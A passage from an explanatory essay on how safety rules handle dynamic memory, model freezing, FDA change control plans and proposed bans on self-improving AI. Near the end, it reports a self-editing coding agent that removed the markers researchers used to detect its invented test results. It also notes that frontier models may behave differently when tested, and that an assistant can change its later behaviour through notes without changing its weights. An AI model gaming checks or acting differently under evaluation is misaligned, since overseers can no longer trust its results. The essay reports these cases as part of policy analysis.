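```rust
let copy = data.to_vec();   // request a block and copy the message into it
process(copy);              // process takes over the block
log(copy.len());            // rejected: copy no longer owns the block
```

The equivalent of the third line in C might read memory that the program had already freed, but in Rust the programmer has to correct the line before the program can run. Rust does not prevent fragmentation, unpredictable timing or running out of memory.

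An operating system has to do some things that the compiler can't check, such as communicating directly with hardware. For these cases, programmers can mark a section of code as "unsafe", which allows a few operations that are otherwise banned. Like MISRA's deviations, these marks let a reviewer find every exception and examine it closely.

Google has published the best evidence on what happens when a large project adopts such a language. In 2019, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android, its operating system for phones, according to the security company ThreatDown. In 2025, the share fell below 20% for the first time, according to Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

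Vander Stoep also compared Rust with C and C++. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines.

The comparison is observational, because Google did not assign tasks to languages at random. The C and C++ figure also comes from older code, which attackers and researchers have had longer to examine. Google has other defences that reduce the harm from such flaws. The one flaw in Rust was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Android's memory allocator places protected regions around some blocks, so an overflow that might have silently corrupted data caused a crash instead. This made the flaw impossible to exploit and helped Google find it before release.

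These factors are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If Google had found only one in ten of the flaws in its Rust code, its C and C++ code would still have about 500 times as many per million lines. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but Google's data are much better evidence of a benefit than anything available for MISRA C.

Using Rust doesn't seem to have slowed Google's programmers either. Google compared code changes of similar size by its own Android developers, many of whom use both languages. Changes in Rust needed about 20% fewer revisions than those in C++ and spent about 25% less time in review. Google had to undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++. Some of these differences may reflect the kinds of work developers chose to do in Rust.

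Even so, Google has not adopted an absolute ban. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe sections, and Vander Stoep writes that "simply banning unsafe code is not workable" in an operating system. Google plans to train programmers to use these sections properly.

Monthly totals of repaired flaws are a poor measure of progress since then, because they also depend on how hard people look for flaws and when Google releases the repairs. Arghire (2026) reported a total in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that was more than eight times the one in *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, although Android's code can't have become that much worse in a month.

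### What if proof becomes cheap?

An advantage of the ban on malloc is that a tool can always check it. But someone may be able to prove that a particular program handles memory correctly, which is called formal verification. This used to take too much work for most software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

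In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. This kind of testing can find crashes but can't show that no input will cause one.

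Claude proved that each of 239 test programs that call the libraries will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Some programs did not have this property at first, and Claude had to repair them before it could complete the proof. It found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

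A small program called a proof checker examines each step of such a proof and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, so people can accept a proof that passes without trusting Claude's reasoning or reading 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that this makes proofs an ideal task for AI, since a model that writes nonsense has to try again. The proofs are also about the compiled machine code, so a compiler mistake can't invalidate them.

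Machine-checked proofs weaken the case for banning malloc. A rule could let engineers either leave out dynamic memory or supply such a proof that their program uses it safely. Inspectors could enforce this rule about as reliably as the ban, because a checker can always determine whether a proof is valid. Programmers with a good use for malloc would no longer have to give it up because of other people's mistakes.

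But the 239 proofs would not be enough for a car. They apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a fairly simple family of processors. Work on more common processors has begun. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, which is found in most PCs and servers and is harder to model than RISC-V.

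The proofs also leave out some of the problems that led MISRA to ban dynamic memory. A fuzz test typically processes one input and exits, and the operating system then recovers all its memory. A library that leaked a little memory with each message could pass the test and later use up a controller's memory. A proof that a program exits normally also doesn't show that it will respond within milliseconds. Engineers would have to state and prove these requirements separately.

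Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, make a similar point in general terms in *The proof is in the spec*. They think that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and how to model the program's surroundings. Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs. A payment program may send money to the wrong account without ever crashing. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), logic bugs like this rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

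A ban on malloc would not catch that bug either. For faults in memory use, bans may still make proofs easier, since a program without recursion or dynamic memory has fewer possible behaviours to cover. Bans also remain useful where nobody can state the desired result precisely enough to prove it. For example, nobody knows how to write "never act against the customer's interests" as a mathematical statement, as engineers can with "never use a block after freeing it". An inspector could still check whether a travel assistant keeps a file of notes about the customer.

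## How aviation software rules treat dynamic behaviour

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, sets objectives that a company must meet before regulators will approve its software. It has no list of banned constructs, although many programmers believe that aviation rules forbid dynamic memory and recursion. Software may call malloc in flight if the company can produce the required evidence, but this is often so hard that many companies ban dynamic memory themselves.

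RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe jointly wrote DO-178C, which EUROCAE calls ED-12C. The first DO-178 appeared in 1982 and the current edition in December 2011. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, Holloway and Graydon (2018) report that the committee had instructions to keep the standard "objective-based" and its objectives "technology independent". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, accept compliance with DO-178C as a way to get software approved.

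A typical objective in DO-178C requires engineers to check that the source code follows the project's own coding standard. Few objectives specify a result, such as never running out of memory. Most of DO-178C is therefore process-based, although people in aviation call it objective-based.

The belief that aviation rules ban dynamic features has some basis. For all but the least critical software, DO-178C requires the company seeking approval to write its own design standards, and it gives excluding recursion and dynamic objects as examples of what these might contain. It also gives the absence of "unbounded" recursion as an example of what makes a design verifiable, which does not rule out a function that calls itself at most five times. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, lists "unbounded recursive algorithm" among the terms that DO-178C (2011)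 newly defined.

### Five levels

Before DO-178C applies, a safety assessment of the whole system assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The examples below come from a Boeing engineer's talk, *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), and the numbers of objectives come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

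| Level | Severity | Example of a failure or its effects | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | No fuel flows from the reserve tank and the engines stop | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | The crew struggles to fly the aircraft, or some passengers suffer serious or fatal injuries | 69 |
| C | Major | A fire system releases gas into the cabin when there is no fire | 62 |
| D | Minor | A navigation database becomes unavailable and the aircraft changes route | 26 |
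| E | No effect | An emergency beacon fails | 0 |

The biggest increase in requirements is between levels D and C. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that applicants at level D don't have to submit source code as evidence, which makes it easier to use commercial software whose maker keeps the code secret. From level C up, engineers have to review the code. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but more of its objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking.

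DO-178C words an objective the same way at every level where it applies. The levels differ in which objectives apply and which need independence. At level E, the standard places no limits on how a program uses memory.

### Tracing and covering the code

DO-178C requires traceability between requirements, code and tests, in both directions. An engineer must be able to start from a requirement and find the code that implements it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. (This is awkward for machine learning in aircraft, since nobody sets a weight to meet a requirement.)

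Traceability requirements can rule out harmless code. Elliott describes a reusable component with three functions, push, pop and peek, in a program that never calls peek. Under the previous edition, DO-178B, peek counted as dead code, which engineers had to remove. DO-178C lets unneeded code stay in the source files if the applicant shows that the finished program doesn't contain it and that procedures will keep it out of later versions.

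To measure structural coverage, engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. If a part never ran, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose. Every test that counts towards coverage must trace to a requirement, so adding tests just to run the remaining lines is not enough.

The measure of coverage depends on the level. Suppose a program decides whether to deploy the engines' thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing:

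```c
if (on_ground && (wheels_spinning || override)) {
    deploy_reversers();
}
```

Level C requires statement coverage, which means that every statement runs at least once. One test in which the reversers deploy is enough here. Level B adds decision coverage, so the whole condition must be true in one test and false in another. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each of the three inputs can change the result by itself. Four tests can do this:

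| Test | On ground | Wheels spinning | Override | Reversers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 3 and 4 only in the override.

### Stack, memory and time

DO-178C also requires engineers to examine how much stack a program uses and how long it takes in the worst case. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), a proposed memo for applicants, describes how to analyse the stack without running the program. Engineers list every function, find how much space each one needs, and map which functions call which. Suppose a function needs 64 bytes and calls either a logging routine that needs 200 or a filter that needs 120. The filter in turn calls a square-root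 routine that needs 40. The path through the filter needs 224 bytes and the path through the logging routine needs 264, so the worst case is 264 bytes.

Recursion puts a loop in the map of function calls, so total stack use cannot be bounded unless the applicant can prove how deep the calls go. Engineers can also measure stack use by filling the stack with a known pattern, running the program and checking how much of the pattern is left. But except in simple programs, it is hard to be sure that a test has reached the worst case.

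For level A software, EASA's memo also proposed that applicants decide whether the software should monitor its stack during flight, because a hardware fault or corrupted data could cause an overflow even if the analysis had ruled one out. The same guidance would apply to the heap, the region from which malloc takes blocks. The memo was non-binding, and applicants could propose other activities that gave EASA equal confidence.

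When applicants assess a program's timing, they must account for the effects of the compiler, the linker (which joins the compiled parts of a program) and the hardware. Pothon notes that reviewing the code may not be enough and that some tests may be necessary. Calls to malloc make timing harder to assess because the time they take varies.

None of these objectives forbids recursion or dynamic memory, but an applicant who uses either has more to prove. Fixed buffers are usually cheaper to certify than dynamic memory.

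### Seven ways memory can fail

RTCA and EUROCAE publish supplements that add to or change the objectives of DO-178C for particular techniques. DO-332, the supplement on object-oriented programming and related techniques, includes an objective to "verify the use of dynamic memory management is robust", as quoted by LDRA, a company that sells testing tools.

DO-332 lists seven vulnerabilities in dynamic memory. Comar, Dross and colleagues, in *Dynamic Memory Management in Critical Embedded Software*, reproduce the list and restate each vulnerability as something the applicant must ensure:

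| Vulnerability | What can go wrong | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous references | The program receives a block that is invalid or already in use | Every new block is valid and free |
| Fragmentation starvation | The free space lies in pieces that are too small | No request fails because of fragmentation when there is enough space in total |
| Deallocation starvation | Blocks that the program can no longer reach stay reserved | No request fails because the system has not recovered such blocks |
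| Heap memory exhaustion | The program needs more memory than there is | Enough memory is available for everything the program does |
| Premature deallocation | The program frees a block it still needs | Every block stays reserved until its last use |
| Lost update and stale reference | The memory manager moves a block, but part of the program still uses the old address | All references stay consistent when blocks move |
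| Time-bound allocation or deallocation | A request or release takes too long | Every request and release finishes within a known time |

The car controller that leaked a block of memory with every damaged message would fail a check for deallocation starvation. LDRA suggests evidence that could reveal such a fault, including records of every allocation and release, and tests of individual functions that try different sequences of the two.

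Under MISRA C's ban, reviewers could disagree about whether a pool of fixed slots counts as dynamic allocation. DO-332 also avoids this problem, because it treats pools as one of several techniques for managing dynamic memory. An applicant who uses a pool has to address every vulnerability on the list except the one about moving blocks, since a pool never moves them.

The choice of technique determines who has to deal with each vulnerability. With malloc and free, the application's programmers are responsible for the first five in the table, and DO-332 marks fragmentation as difficult for anyone to rule out. With a garbage collector, the programmers only have to show that there is enough memory in total, and the collector's supplier is responsible for the rest.

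Languages such as Rust, which track the owner of each block of memory, offer another option. Comar and colleagues, who work for companies that specialise in Ada and Rust, argue that with ownership tracking, application programmers have to deal only with fragmentation and memory exhaustion. This holds only if the underlying allocator returns valid blocks and works within a known time, which someone still has to show.

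### An apparent conflict at level D

DO-332 requires the software's architecture to include a strategy for managing memory, even at level D. The parts of DO-178C that deal with checking memory apply only at level C and above. A company that wrote a level D program in an object-oriented language therefore seemed to face a burden that a company using older methods did not.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software (2020), a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, examined the conflict in a paper on how the two documents treat memory management. It concluded that level D applicants must have a strategy and describe it, but that only applicants at level C or above must demonstrate that their strategy is robust.

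The Forum justified the difference by how the programs use memory. Traditional flight software usually takes memory from fixed pools or allocates it all at start-up. Object-oriented programs routinely allocate and release memory as they run, and a badly chosen memory scheme could stop the software from doing its job, which even level D software must do.

This reading makes the two documents consistent, although the Forum's paper is not official policy. It also means a level D strategy may never get a thorough check. Tests against the program's main requirements might reveal a bad strategy but could easily miss a slow leak. This is a reasonable risk when the worst outcome is a change of route.

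### From distrust to conditional acceptance

In object-oriented programming, a class groups data with the functions that work on it, and a subclass can replace some of those functions. When another part of the program calls one of them, the version that runs may depend on which object is in use at that moment. This is useful but hard to check, because a reviewer can't always tell from the call which code will run.

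Elliott gives the example of a class that controls speed. One function raises the speed, so it can't be zero afterwards, and another function can safely divide a distance by the speed to find the remaining time. Then someone writes a subclass that sets the speed differently and leaves the first function empty. Older code calls the empty function, the speed stays at zero, and the program fails when it divides by zero.

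In the early 2000s, people in commercial aviation saw object-oriented methods as new and unproven, according to LDRA. A team of software specialists from the certification authorities published papers on their concerns in 2000 and 2002. NASA, Boeing and others began a handbook of good practice in 2000 but stopped work on it in 2005. Elliott recounts that the group writing the supplement spent two years trying to build on the handbook, made little progress, and abandoned it. The group then gained new members, including three compiler specialists, and based its rules on type theory, the formal study of what kinds of data each part of a program may use.

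The result was an objective to verify that a subclass can safely replace its parent wherever the program relies on this. An applicant can prove this formally, run all the parent's tests on each subclass, or test every function that could run at each call. LDRA considers running the parent's tests the most practical option for most teams. In Elliott's example, a test of the parent would raise the speed and check that it was no longer zero, and the subclass would fail that test. By 2013, EASA had dropped the section on object-oriented methods from its draft memo because DO-332 covered the subject.

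Garbage collection has met more resistance because it can pause a program unpredictably, which is unacceptable in flight controls. In 2011, Elliott described it as "still somewhat controversial", with critics who considered it too complicated. DO-332 allows applicants to use it, but Comar and colleagues report that certifying a collector often costs too much. A version of Java for real-time systems was meant to make garbage collection suitable for critical software, but few projects adopted it.

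### Companies write their own bans

From level C up, DO-178C requires an applicant to have a coding standard and to check that the code follows it, but the applicant chooses the standard's contents. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* lists MISRA C, SPARK (a restricted form of Ada) and the Joint Strike Fighter's C++ rules among the popular choices. An aircraft program's coding standard may therefore ban malloc even though DO-178C does not.

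Such a ban can save a lot of work. AdaCore's *Access Types Without Allocators Policy (DYN03)* describes a set of restrictions under which an Ada compiler rejects any program that allocates or frees memory dynamically. Fragmentation and heap exhaustion can't occur, so the applicant doesn't have to analyse them. AdaCore's *Minimal Dynamic Allocation Policy (DYN04)* allows allocation only at start-up and forbids releasing memory at any time. Comar and colleagues say this is the most common way to use the heap in critical software, because the applicant only has to show that there is enough memory at the start.

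Because each project sets these bans itself, a company can replace them when a better method appears. A team that moves from C to Rust could drop its ban on malloc and prove the remaining items on DO-332's list, without waiting for RTCA to revise DO-178C, which last took from 2005 to 2011.

### Is a coverage measure an objective?

Elliott complained that DO-178B was not "goal oriented" enough and that some of its objectives were prescribed methods. He gave the example of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). There may be several ways to test software thoroughly, but an objective to achieve MC/DC allows no alternative.

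DO-178C keeps MC/DC, though several of its provisions partly answer the criticism. According to the FAA, applicants may propose alternative methods, which the authorities consider case by case. Applicants may also measure coverage on either the source code or the compiled program. Pothon stresses that coverage is meant to check tests that engineers have already derived from the requirements, not to determine which tests they write. But he also remarks that people argue more about the exact meaning of MC/DC than about how it helps to find errors.

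The definition matters because a strict version of MC/DC can work like a construct ban. Consider this condition, in which the input a appears twice:

```c
if ((a && b) || (!a && c))
```

The strict version requires engineers to change the first a while everything else stays the same. No set of tests can do this, because the second a changes too, so the programmer would have to rewrite a harmless line. DO-178C officially allows a looser version, which regulators had already accepted in practice. Under the looser version, engineers can change a while b is true and c is false, because a can then affect the result only through its first appearance.

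Elliott's criticism is still partly right. A level A applicant who prefers a measure other than MC/DC has to persuade the authorities individually. But MC/DC prescribes how to check the tests and, in its looser form, leaves programmers largely free in how they design the program.

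## Rules that stop learning systems from changing in use

Aviation authorities and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already limit how machine-learning systems may change after approval. The aviation authorities are starting with systems whose weights stay fixed in service. The FDA lets a medical device change if its maker has described in advance the change and how to test it. These limits are among the closest equivalents to a ban on self-modification in AI.

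### Why tests need a fixed model

A frozen model has the same weights in service as it had when engineers tested it. A system with online learning keeps adjusting its weights in response to new data, so it gradually diverges from the version they tested.

Suppose an airline fits its engines with a vibration monitor. The monitor has one learned number, the engine's normal vibration level, and warns the crew when a reading is more than 20% above it. The frozen version keeps the normal level at 100 units, while the online version moves it a tenth of the way towards each new reading.

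Before release, engineers simulate a broken fan blade that suddenly raises vibration to 130, and both versions warn immediately. In service, however, a bearing begins to wear, and vibration rises by 1% per flight.

| Flight | Vibration | Above the frozen normal level | Online normal level | Above the online normal level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 10% | 104 | 7% |
| 20 | 122 | 22% | 112 | 9% |
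| 40 | 149 | 49% | 135 | 10% |
| 70 | 201 | 101% | 182 | 10% |

The frozen monitor first warns on flight 19. The online version never warns, because the level it treats as normal rises with the vibration and the gap between them never exceeds 10%.

Online learning also has advantages. If a mechanic replaces a part and the healthy engine now runs at 125, the frozen monitor will give a false warning on every flight until someone resets it, and the crew may start to ignore its warnings. The online version will stop giving the false warning after two flights.

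The engineers could have found the problem with the worn bearing by testing the update rule on slowly rising readings. Because the monitor learns only one number, they could even prove how large the gap would get. This is much harder for a neural network with millions of weights, because each update depends on all the earlier ones and on data nobody had during testing. An airline with 200 such monitors would also soon have 200 different versions, none tested in its current form.

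In ordinary aircraft software, engineers can partly make up for gaps in testing by reading the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this works badly for neural networks. People can't interpret individual weights, and coverage measures don't help because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The evidence that a neural network is safe therefore comes largely from its training data and its test results. Online learning adds training data that nobody has reviewed and puts the test results out of date.

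### What aviation authorities accept

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning. The paper is non-binding guidance and limits only its own scope, so the exclusion is not strictly a ban. But a manufacturer that wanted to use online learning in flight would have no agreed way to show that it was safe.

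EASA also limits how critical a machine-learning component may be, using the same scale as for other aircraft software, from A (most critical) to E. For now, it will not accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers, at levels A or B. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. EASA cites limited experience and says there are not yet ways to meet some of its most demanding objectives.

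Engineers can still develop a new version of a frozen model on the ground. But under EASA's approach, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, approval does not automatically carry over after a change. Even moving the same model to different hardware requires analyzing which safety evidence must be reassessed.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first approvals will be for learned AI. One early project is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a level D function, in which the pilot makes the decision, so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to require without much risk.

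The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft, describes the process as "objective based". But the draft allows only supervised offline learning, at level C or below, which the presentation says limits risk by "preventing online learning". Like AUTOSAR's C++ guidelines, the draft combines a limit on a construct with other kinds of rule.

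According to the presentation, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Online learning doesn't fit this, because a correct system could become incorrect within days.

None of this was final in late 2026. SAE's first ballot on the joint standard drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

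EASA is also turning its guidance into regulation. It proposed its first detailed specifications on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later (Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*). The public had until March to comment, and as of September EASA had not published its responses (AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

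In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that can operate with no person present and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Covering reinforcement learning need not mean allowing systems to learn in flight, because developers can train a model in a simulator and freeze it before installing it in an aircraft.

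### What "not recommended" means in industry

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function that acts only in emergencies may fail in up to one emergency in 10. The limit is one in 100 at SIL 2, one in 1,000 at SIL 3 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

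The third part of the standard, IEC 61508-3, covers software and grades programming techniques by level. Two entries in its 2010 edition concern systems that change their own behaviour. One is AI-based fault correction, in which software uses AI to help decide how to respond to a fault. The other is dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system moves functions from failed parts to working ones. The standard lists both as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation for or against either at SIL 1.

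Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* treats the AI entry as covering AI in general, but the entry's title refers only to fault correction. A neural network that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close is not correcting faults in the control system, so a company could reasonably argue that the entry doesn't apply to it.

"Not recommended" is also weaker than "prohibited". A company may use either technique at SIL 2 or above if it gives its reasons during safety planning and the assessor agrees. This resembles a deviation from a required MISRA guideline, and it puts much of the burden on the assessor, who may have little evidence to judge by. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical systems. The paper discusses a technical report on AI and functional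 safety that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in January 2024.

Dynamic reconfiguration is easier to avoid in some systems than in others. When part of a chemical plant's control system fails, the simplest response is often to shut the plant down. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so being able to move a function to a working computer may be worth the extra difficulty of testing every arrangement.

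### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Medical software is used with new equipment and new groups of patients, so freezing it permanently could make it less accurate over time. But a manufacturer may have to seek separate authorisation for each significant change, which takes time. The FDA's alternative is the predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains.

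The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), a plan should describe the intended modifications, give the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact.

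Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. The company trained the software on images from two makes of scanner and expects hospitals to start buying a third, which produces images with different contrast.

The plan first describes the modification, retraining the model on images from the new scanners. It also lists what will stay the same: the software will still look only for collapsed lungs in adults, and a radiologist will still read every image. A promise to "improve the model as new data arrive" would be too vague, because nobody could tell which changes it allowed.

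Next, the protocol specifies where the images will come from, who will label them, how engineers will retrain the model, and which images they will set aside for testing. It also sets the pass marks before anyone sees the results. In this example, the retrained model must find at least 93% of collapsed lungs in images from the old scanners and at least 90% in images from the new ones, and it must wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy patients.

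| Measure | Original model | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found, old scanners | 94% | 89% | 94% |
| Collapsed lungs found, new scanners | 84% | 93% | 92% |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| Meets every pass mark | No | No | Yes |

The engineers first retrained the model using only images from the new scanners, and it got worse on images from the old ones, a common problem when training continues on new data alone. For the second retraining, they mixed old and new images. The company discarded the first version, released the second, and told hospitals what had changed. With online learning, the software in a hospital that had just replaced its scanners might also have got worse on images from older machines, with nobody checking those results.

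The impact assessment covers the modification's benefits and risks, and how the protocol controls those risks. For instance, if large city hospitals buy the new scanners first, retraining could help their patients but harm people in small towns, who are still scanned on old machines. The separate pass mark for old scanners protects against this.

If the company tests the second version on 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs from the new scanners, its score of 92% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be slightly below 90%. The plan's protocol should therefore specify whether the pass mark applies to the measured score or to the low end of the margin of error.

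Repeated attempts are another weakness. If each inadequate version of a model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company retrains and tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10), assuming the results are independent. A good protocol would limit the number of attempts or require new test images.

### Freezing compared with planned change

A freeze is easy to check if an inspector has access to the weights. The inspector can calculate a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, and compare it with the hash of the approved version. Changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a different hash. As with the ban on calling malloc, an inspector can tell whether the rule was broken without judging whether a particular change is dangerous.

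But the hash does not show whether the model still works well. The X-ray software finds only 84% of collapsed lungs in images from the new scanners, and a strict freeze would harm patients by keeping it at that rate until the company obtained a new authorisation.

A change control plan takes more work to enforce. An inspector can still use a hash to identify the version in each hospital, but also has to check that the company kept the test images out of training, labelled them correctly and didn't hide failed attempts. The plan combines all three kinds of rule. It limits which parts of the device may change, sets results that the new version must achieve, and prescribes a procedure for achieving them.

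Under a plan, the device can stay frozen between releases, so the system in service can still be the one that was tested. In principle, a plan could even let a device retrain itself, if it ran the agreed tests on a separate copy and switched to the new weights only if they passed. The vibration monitor was dangerous because its new normal level took effect after every flight without any such test.

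The aviation authorities have good reason to be stricter for now, since they have little experience with machine learning and a bad update could affect a whole fleet. But if manufacturers can define the changes and test them reliably, planned change keeps most of the safety benefit of a freeze while still letting systems improve.

### What frontier models lack

The X-ray software has one narrow task. Doctors can usually establish whether a patient had a collapsed lung, so the company can measure how often the software is right and compare versions on that measure. EASA similarly requires applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate, such as weather and geographical area, and to use data that represent those conditions.

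Nobody can write such a description for a frontier model that people use to plan holidays, write software and ask for legal advice. A developer could set pass marks for a thousand tasks, but a retrained model might pass them all and still be worse at something the developer didn't test. Many tasks also have no agreed right answer. And a frontier model may behave differently when it detects a test, which isn't a realistic concern with the X-ray software. A change control plan for a frontier model would therefore provide much weaker assurance than one for a medical device, unless the plan covered only a narrow use.

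EASA's latest proposal, Issue 03, has a similar limit. It covers AI built for specific jobs, according to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), while artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The proposal also covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but strictly limits how critical their jobs can be.

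A freeze on weights would be much easier to apply to frontier models, since developers normally keep the weights fixed in use. But it would also achieve less, because the travel assistant can change its later behaviour by adding a line to its notes or standing instructions, without changing the hash of its weights. To get the equivalent of a frozen aircraft system, a regulator would have to freeze those files too, and the assistant could no longer remember that a customer prefers an aisle seat.

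A freeze on deployed systems also doesn't restrict how developers build the next model, which is a concern of the bills on self-improving AI.

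## Proposed bans on self-improving AI

In the second half of 2026, lawmakers in Washington and California proposed to stop or slow the use of AI models to build more capable ones. Their main target is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. A developer can do this even if it freezes the weights of every model it releases. The term "self-improvement" also has two other meanings, and a ban on one kind can leave the others legal.

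### Three meanings of self-improvement

In the most literal sense, a model improves itself by changing its own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write study notes on short passages, mostly conclusions that followed from each one. Further training on these notes changed the model's weights. The model then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passages without access to the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. It also tended to forget older passages as it learned new ones.

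An agent can also improve without changing its weights, by rewriting its scaffold or standing instructions. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent edit its own program over many rounds while the model inside it stayed the same. The agent added better file-editing tools and a step that compares several solutions before choosing one. Its score on a test of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. When the researchers asked it to stop inventing test results, one version removed the markers they used to detect invented results.

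The bills mostly concern AI that does the research to produce its successor. *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this an especially consequential use of AI in science. A company might have hundreds of copies of a model write training code, run experiments and look for errors in data. The result is a new model with new weights. The old model is unchanged, so an inspector who checked its hash would find nothing wrong.

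### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic is the best-documented current example. It gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, as the American magazine Reason also reported. If so, progress without AI would have been less than one and a half times as fast as before.

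The estimate has limits. Well-specified tasks have a clear measure of success, so progress on them may differ from progress on tasks such as choosing which research question to pursue. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

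A legal limit that took effect only when a company observed enough acceleration from its current models might not yet apply to Anthropic, by the company's own account. A limit based on expected acceleration could apply earlier, but a company could avoid it by making a modest forecast.

### What lawmakers have proposed

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office, the act would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules.

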